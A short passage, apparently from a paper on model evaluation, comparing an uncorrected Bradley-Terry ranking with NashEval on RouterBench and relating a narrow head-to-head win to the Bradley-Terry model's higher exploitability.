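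On RouterBench, the uncorrected Bradley-Terry model beats NashEval by 0.014, or about 50.7% to 49.3% if there are no ties, although Ma and colleagues say that direct comparisons favour NashEval over every competitor on both benchmarks. This result is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model's higher exploitability, because a method can narrowly beat one opponent and still be more vulnerable to others.
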